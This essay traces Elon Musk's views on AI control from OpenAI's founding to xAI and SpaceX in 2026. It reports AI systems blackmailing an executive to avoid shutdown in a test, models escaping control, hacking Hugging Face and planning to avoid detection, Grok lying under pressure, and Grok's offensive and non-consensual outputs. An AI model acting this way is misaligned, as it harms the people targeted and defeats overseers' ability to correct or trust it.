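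This was less than permanent one-man rule, but under the email's terms Musk's appointees could have kept their majority on the board. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block a newcomer. Once Musk had filled his four seats on a board of seven, his appointees could have rejected every new candidate. Investors who expected a seat would presumably have objected, but nothing in the email required Musk to let the board grow.

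In court, Musk gave an ordinary investor's reasons for wanting control of OpenAI. Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026) reports him saying that it made sense for him to have control at first because he was providing almost all the money, and that he would lose it as others invested. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he compared this to Tesla, where his majority stake had shrunk to about 15%, though the comparison is awkward because he still runs Tesla.

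OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) gives more personal reasons, reporting that Musk said he had been burned in the past by not having full control and that he needed $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars. Altman testified that Musk refused to sign a contract making his control temporary. In Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman also recalls that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, Musk said he hadn't thought about it much, but maybe it should pass to his children. Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) quotes Altman's objection that no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are".

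### The letter of 20 September

On 20 September, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman had both signed. They wrote that they still wanted to work with Musk, and were willing to give up shares and make themselves easy to fire. But they said they had been careless, because imagining success had seemed so hubristic that they never seriously considered what it would mean.

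They objected that Musk's terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want this, but during the negotiation he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They expected him to keep control as AGI came closer, whatever he intended at the time. Musk had argued that their greatest power was their freedom to leave. They answered that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual, so a resignation would no longer restrain him.

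They then used Musk's own fear to argue against his position. They said OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and they shared his worry that Hassabis could create one. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to", especially since other structures were available.

In the letter, Brockman and Sutskever also told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement and didn't understand why he cared so much about the title of chief executive. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. They admitted that hopes of a financial return had kept them from challenging Musk sooner.

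Musk replied nine minutes later: "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He wrote that they could either leave and do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for them to create a start-up. He did not answer the argument about dictatorship. Less than an hour later, he added that his earlier terms were no longer on offer.

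Musk testified that the co-founders had gone back on an agreement and really wanted as many shares as possible for themselves. Their own admission about money gives this some support, as do notes Brockman wrote in November 2017 while considering whether to commit to the nonprofit. "The true answer is that we want him out," he wrote. He also predicted that if they later created a for-profit company without Musk, "his story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". OpenAI replies that Brockman was worrying about a promise he then declined to make, and that nobody lied to Musk.

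Musk's distrust was reasonable, but it doesn't resolve the problem the letter raised, which would apply to any founder in his position, however honest his partners were. Both sides had been ready to let him control the company at first, but they lacked a binding way to end that control.

### Tesla and the exit

After the talks collapsed, Musk proposed that OpenAI join Tesla, with a budget that would start at $1 billion and grow rapidly. On 31 January 2018 he told the co-founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". That night Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to lead Tesla's AI work, gave him the fullest case for a merger. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing, and Google could easily afford more. Karpathy wrote that if OpenAI published its research without being able to compete, it might be helping Google for free. Tesla, he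 argued, could pay for AI research by selling self-driving cars.

Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever and called Tesla the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google", though he thought even Tesla had a small chance of becoming a counterweight. The co-founders did not want to work at Tesla. The merger would have put OpenAI inside a company Musk already ran, months after they had refused to give him control of a new one. Their September letter had also warned that Tesla's duty to its shareholders could conflict with OpenAI's mission.

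On 20 February 2018 Musk said goodbye to OpenAI's staff. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) gives his stated reason as a conflict with his role at Tesla, which was developing its own AI. That was one reason, but by OpenAI's account he also told the staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla because he believed only Tesla could raise the billions required. The parting was fairly friendly. On 2 April, three days before the film's premiere, Altman sent him a draft of OpenAI's charter, and Musk replied, "Sounds fine".

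### The emails and the film's warning

Musk was talking about an "evil dictator AI" a year before he received the September letter, so the letter was probably not the origin of the film's "immortal dictator." By mid-2016 he had also publicly named both of the film's remedies and was privately afraid of DeepMind, the only AI laboratory he accuses in the film. The letter matters more as evidence that people who shared his fear thought it applied to him.

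The emails don't show where Musk got the idea of immortality. The closest thing to it is the co-founders' question about his death, which Altman described from memory nine years later. If Altman remembered Musk's answer correctly, Musk had considered letting control of AGI pass down his family, in which case the death of the person in charge would not free anyone. In the film, Musk treats a human dictator's death as the one consolation. The date of Paine's interview is unknown, so Musk may have said this before or after the conversation with his co-founders.

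It is also impossible to tell from the emails how much Musk was driven by fear and how much by ambition. Opponents in a lawsuit selected them, and many passages are blacked out. Musk's lawyers, for example, quoted him calling the new company an "essentially philanthropic endeavor", but in the full notes of that call he was discussing how to move from a nonprofit to a type of for-profit corporation. His alarm about DeepMind was probably sincere, since he expressed it to colleagues in private as strongly as he ever did in public. But if he feared that someone else would rule the world with AI, he also had a strong reason to want control of it himself.

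## From the film to xAI: what Musk said and did, 2018 to 2026

In September 2018, five months after the film came out, Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had spent years urging people to slow AI down or regulate it, but nobody had listened. He said he had become more fatalistic and had more or less given up on slowing it down.

Musk was still concerned about who would control AI. In an Axios interview for HBO that November, he presented Neuralink as a way to democratize intelligence. He argued that if people could link their brains to AI, governments and large corporations would have no monopoly on it. The same remedy appears in the film, and it was a long way off. Neuralink first put an implant in a human patient in January 2024, to let him move a computer cursor by thought.

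### The pause letter and xAI

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. *Elon Musk and top AI researchers call for pause* reported that the letter described the race between companies as dangerous and called for independent regulators. No major laboratory paused. Musk was already preparing to compete with them, having registered xAI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared.

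That May, at a Wall Street Journal event, he said there should be a "third horse in the race" against OpenAI and Google. Business2Community also quoted him as saying that AI probably wouldn't try to destroy all of humanity, but "it might put us under strict control". This is close to the film's warning, though it doesn't mention immortality. He still wanted governments involved. In November he told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that regulation would be annoying but "having a referee is a good thing", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’* (2023).

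Musk publicly launched xAI in July 2023, proposing to make AI safe by building a "maximally truth-seeking" AI whose goal was to understand the universe. He argued that such an AI would keep humanity alive because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. He also argued that training an AI to give false but polite answers teaches it to lie, and that a lying AI is dangerous. He has since added a sense of beauty to truth and curiosity. On the podcast Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, he said truth would keep AI sane, curiosity would make it foster other minds, and a sense of beauty would make the future great.

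The main objection is that knowing the truth doesn't determine an AI's goals. Scott Alexander made this sort of argument when xAI launched. Curiosity isn't much of a safeguard either, since a biologist who finds mice fascinating still keeps them in cages, and an AI that valued people as specimens might need only a few of them. At best, the theory offers some protection against extinction but almost none against a dictator, since a dictator can be very interested in the people he rules. It also assumes that developers can reliably give an AI the motives they choose, which is still an unsolved problem.

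### The odds of disaster

In May 2023 Musk called the chance of annihilation small but "not zero". By March 2024 he agreed with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of ending humanity, and he gave the same range for killer robots on Senator Ted Cruz's podcast in 2025. He has never explained how he gets these numbers, so they are better read as a measure of how worried he is than as a calculation. They also concern only extinction. He doesn't seem to have estimated the additional risk of a dictatorship that people survived.

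Musk launched xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported him saying that AI would most likely be good for humanity. He said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would be bad, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". That is a strange consolation for someone who puts the risk at one in five or ten, because everyone else would take the same risk without agreeing to it.

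### The July 2026 interview

Musk gave his fullest account of his views in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). The magazine's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years. He said they were unlikely to be in control. If AI is further above us than we are above chimpanzees, he said, "it's hard to imagine that the chimpanzees would be in charge". He thought it would be "an exercise in vanity" to expect to control such an AI himself, and that the most people could do was try to give it good values.

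Minton Beddoes reminded him that about ten years earlier he had feared that people would, at best, become AI's pet Labradors. "Well, Labradors are pretty happy creatures," he replied. He recommended Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which vastly superior AIs called Minds run a society of great abundance, as the best picture of the future he had read. She objected that the humans in those books have very little agency, and Musk said they have it "in their small way". By 2026 he expected something like the outcome that had been the worst he could think of in the film, an AI that nobody could remove from power, and he hoped the AI would be kind.

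Musk said of AI, "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't." He also said people probably shouldn't use a "stop button" even if they had one, because he expected AI to bring abundance for everyone. That second claim departs further from the 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause. When Minton Beddoes brought up the letter, he said he had been just one of many signatories.

She then asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10% to 20% chance of killing him. "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it," he said, and returned to his point that AI could not be stopped. He neither repeated nor withdrew his estimate, saying only that the risk was above zero. His philosophy was now "Let's enjoy the ride". According to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026), he recorded the interview the day before OpenAI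 disclosed that some of its most advanced models had escaped human control during a security test and hacked a start-up.

Musk also conceded, "It seems like my actions have really accelerated AI," although he hadn't meant them to. Former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic, which was now in the lead. Since everything seemed to speed AI up, he said, he could either be sad about it or join in.

A jury had rejected his suit against OpenAI two months earlier, but he still complained to Minton Beddoes that OpenAI had become "the exact opposite of what I donated the money for".

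### Who controls SpaceX

Minton Beddoes said many people worry that a very small number of powerful people, with Musk at the top of the list, are shaping the world. "When wasn't that the case?" Musk asked. That is a fair question about history, but in the film he had treated control by a small group as a new and possibly permanent danger.

By then xAI belonged to SpaceX, which had sold shares to the public in June. Minton Beddoes was about right to put Musk's share of the votes at "80% odd". The prospectus of 20 May gave 85.1%, as investingLive (2026) reported. Musk held 12.3% of SpaceX's Class A shares, which have one vote each, and 93.6% of its Class B shares, which have ten. Selling new shares would reduce his share of the votes slightly, and JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026) reported that the amended prospectus of 3 June put it at more than 82% after the sale.

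She also said that only shares he controls could be used to remove him. Wang and Binnie had reported for Reuters in April that only a vote of the Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. His 93.6% of the Class B shares therefore protects him more than his share of the total vote does. He could sell enough stock to lose his overall majority and still be able to block his removal. According to SpaceX's amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, his Class B shares also give him the power to elect a majority of the board.

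The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected that these rights have no expiry date. In its letter to SpaceX, CII (2026) asked for companies with unequal voting rights to move to one vote per share within seven years of listing. Musk once told OpenAI's co-founders that his initial control would change quickly, but SpaceX's investors received no such assurance.

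Musk told Minton Beddoes that the founders of Google and Meta had "the same level" of control. They do have voting control, but Larry Page and Sergey Brin share a little over half of the votes at Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg has roughly 60% at Meta. The comparison with Tesla is more awkward for Musk, because SpaceX's board can't fire him. *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026) recalls that he told Tesla's investors he wanted more ownership, but not so much that the board couldn't fire him if he went "crazy".

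His defence was that public investors punish companies for spending on things that take five or ten years to pay off, such as a base on Mars. This is a real problem, and many founders use special shares to deal with it. He added that once AI is in charge, controlling companies won't matter. But if he is right that this will happen within about ten years, control of AI companies matters enormously until then, because the people who have it will choose the values AI starts with.

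### Building first

In August, Musk told SpaceX's staff that the company would train Grok on the "sum total" of its information, including employees' work, according to *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (Hong, 2026). He said the employees would "effectively be the parents of the AI", which would inherit their ideas and beliefs. SpaceX had about 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity for AI and aimed to have 10 by the end of 2027.

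Later that month he spoke to the staff of Cursor, an AI coding company that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. He said AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before anyone else did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, relayed the remarks from The Information and asked why it matters who builds AI first if nobody can control it.

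Musk had given part of the answer in July. Parents don't control their adult children, but they influence what sort of people they become. If the first superintelligence keeps the values it starts with and no rival can catch up, being first matters a great deal. But any developer who trusts his own values more than his competitors' can use this reasoning to justify a race. It also makes Grok's behaviour the best available evidence of the values a superintelligence built by xAI would start with.

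### "Dario is right"

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could catch up. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) reported that Sam Altman agreed and that Musk posted "Dario is right." *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace.

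Two days after his endorsement, Musk told the All-In Summit in Los Angeles that he had perhaps said more than he should have, and that hardly anyone had noticed his attempt to clarify it on X. According to 李's Chinese near-transcript in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, he explained that he meant Amodei was right about how dangerous AI had become, and that he was not endorsing Amodei's plan, which included outside evaluators with employee-level access to each lab and eventually a global agreement.

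He did sound alarmed again when he described AI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for a week and gained administrator access to OpenAI's servers before OpenAI noticed. Their recorded reasoning, he said, included plans to avoid detection. When the host pointed out that military systems are not connected to the internet, Musk answered that they probably still get software updates. In the film, he had imagined DeepMind's AI taking over Google by the same two means, administrator access and a software update, but now he could cite a real incident involving administrator access.

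His own plan was for competitors to test one another's models before release. "Instead of grading your own homework," he said in the English version printed by IBTimes' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026), "you would at least have competitors grading your homework". The details, from this talk and the July interview, are fairly simple:

- xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies would take part.
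- Each would give the others a week or two of access to a new model through an online interface, without handing over the model itself.
- The rivals would run their own tests, for example for help with biological or nuclear weapons, or for deliberate deception.
- Logs of the tests would show whether anyone was trying to copy the model.
- If a company ignored a serious danger, the others would alert the US or Chinese government, which could restrict the release.

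Musk compared this with Hollywood's film ratings, which the studios set up themselves to keep the government from censoring them. He had also put the idea to DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. The plan's strengths are that rivals have the expertise, would enjoy finding faults, and could start at once. But companies that all want to release quickly might learn to go easy on each other, and a week may not be enough to catch a model that hides what it is doing. The plan also covers only models that a company is about to release, so it might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began in OpenAI's own security testing.

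The plan would not slow anyone down by more than a week or two, either. Grech (2026) pointed out in *Dario Is Right* that Anthropic had committed to admitting outside evaluators and Altman had promised the same, while Musk's three words did not commit him to anything.

He has since gone back and forth. In October he returned to his 2014 fear that humanity was only the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he now thought this could count as success if humanity spread superintelligence beyond Earth. Two weeks later he said AI might defeat people, including him, according to РИА Новости's *Люди могут быть "повержены" искусственным интеллектом, считает Маск* (2026).

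### xAI's safety record

xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and a full version that August. The full version dealt with two dangers, people misusing the models and humans losing control of them. For the second, xAI's main test was MASK, which measures how often a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. xAI would release a model if it lied in fewer than half of these cases. Grok 4 lied in 43% and so passed. For a company whose whole theory of safety is truth-seeking, that is a remarkably low bar.

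Anthropic tested an earlier model, Grok 3 Beta, in an experiment it published in June 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*. Each model managed a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Grok blackmailed him in 80% of runs, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 did so in 96%. The scenario was artificial and the models are now old, but Musk later recommended this kind of testing by rivals.

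In July 2025, the day before the Grok 4 launch, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Users then found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's own posts before answering controversial questions. Landymore also lists Grok's racist remarks, white supremacist conspiracy theories and suspiciously warm praise for Musk. Around the start of 2026, Grok produced sexualized images of real people without their consent, and regulators in several countries opened investigations.

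xAI has also been unstable. All 11 of Musk's original co-founders had left by May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The article also quoted LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, an AI investor who has long been at odds with Musk, calling xAI "a complete train wreck".

### His forecasts

Musk has been predicting dangerous or superhuman AI for more than a decade. He made the 2014 forecast in a comment he posted on the website Edge and then deleted, the 2020 one in an interview with The New York Times, and the 2024 one in a post on X.

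| Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | A risk of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, ten at most | Nothing of the sort by 2019; hard to judge by 2024, because he never said what would count |
| July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in under five years | Missed |
| March 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | Missed |
| March 2024 | AI probably smarter than all humans combined by 2029 | Open |
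| July 2026 | AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years | Open |

Musk's own statements show that two of his forecasts were clearly wrong. The 2020 forecast ran out in July 2025, the month he boasted that Grok 4 was smarter than "almost all graduate students". In July 2026 he told The Economist that AI was better at writing software than at least 90% of professional programmers. Even in the field where AI is strongest, that falls short of being smarter than every human. His 2026 forecast also put the date for AI to overtake all of humanity about two years later than his 2024 forecast had.

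Then, on 22 November 2026, he replied to the science presenter Liv Boeree on X: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". In the film he had spoken of digital superintelligence that "far exceeds any human". In July he had not yet rated AI above the best human programmers, let alone above people at everything. He may have thought AI had improved enormously in four months, but it seems more likely that he was using "super intelligence" more loosely than in the film. *Welcome to the Singularity* (Young, 2026) notes that he had also welcomed people to the singularity because of an update to Tesla's driving software.

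In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) writes that a timeline from Musk "means nothing", though he thinks many of Musk's beliefs are sincere. Dismissing the timelines this way is a little harsh, because although Musk's dates have been too early, he expected rapid progress when many experts did not.

### Three readings of his course

Musk says he has been building counterweights all along. He told The Economist that for "the longest time" he declined to take part in AI, then created OpenAI because Google had close to a monopoly, and joined the race again when he saw he couldn't stop it. This explanation fits the founding of both OpenAI and xAI. It fits his speech at Cursor much less well, because he wanted to be first, and a counterweight only has to keep up with the leader. He also admits that OpenAI, his first counterweight, made the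 problem worse.

Minton Beddoes suggested that Musk used to sound worried but now seemed to have decided AI was inevitable and to be hoping for the best. "Yes, pretty much," he answered, though he also told her that he could go from exhilaration to terror about AI within a single day. He was already fatalistic in 2018, and two months after the interview he was calling AI very dangerous again. He does seem to have changed his view of what comes after humans lose control, which he once feared and now often looks forward to.

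Landymore calls Musk's outlook "self-serving", and it does suit his financial interests. SpaceX's plans depend on AI growing very fast, and Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that Anthropic alone was paying it $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Musk therefore has a lot to gain from the belief that nobody can stop AI and that the right response is to build it first. Money can't explain his fear, which he expressed in private years before he had an AI company to sell. It better explains why, since 2017, he has repeatedly responded to the danger of one person controlling AI with a company that he controls.
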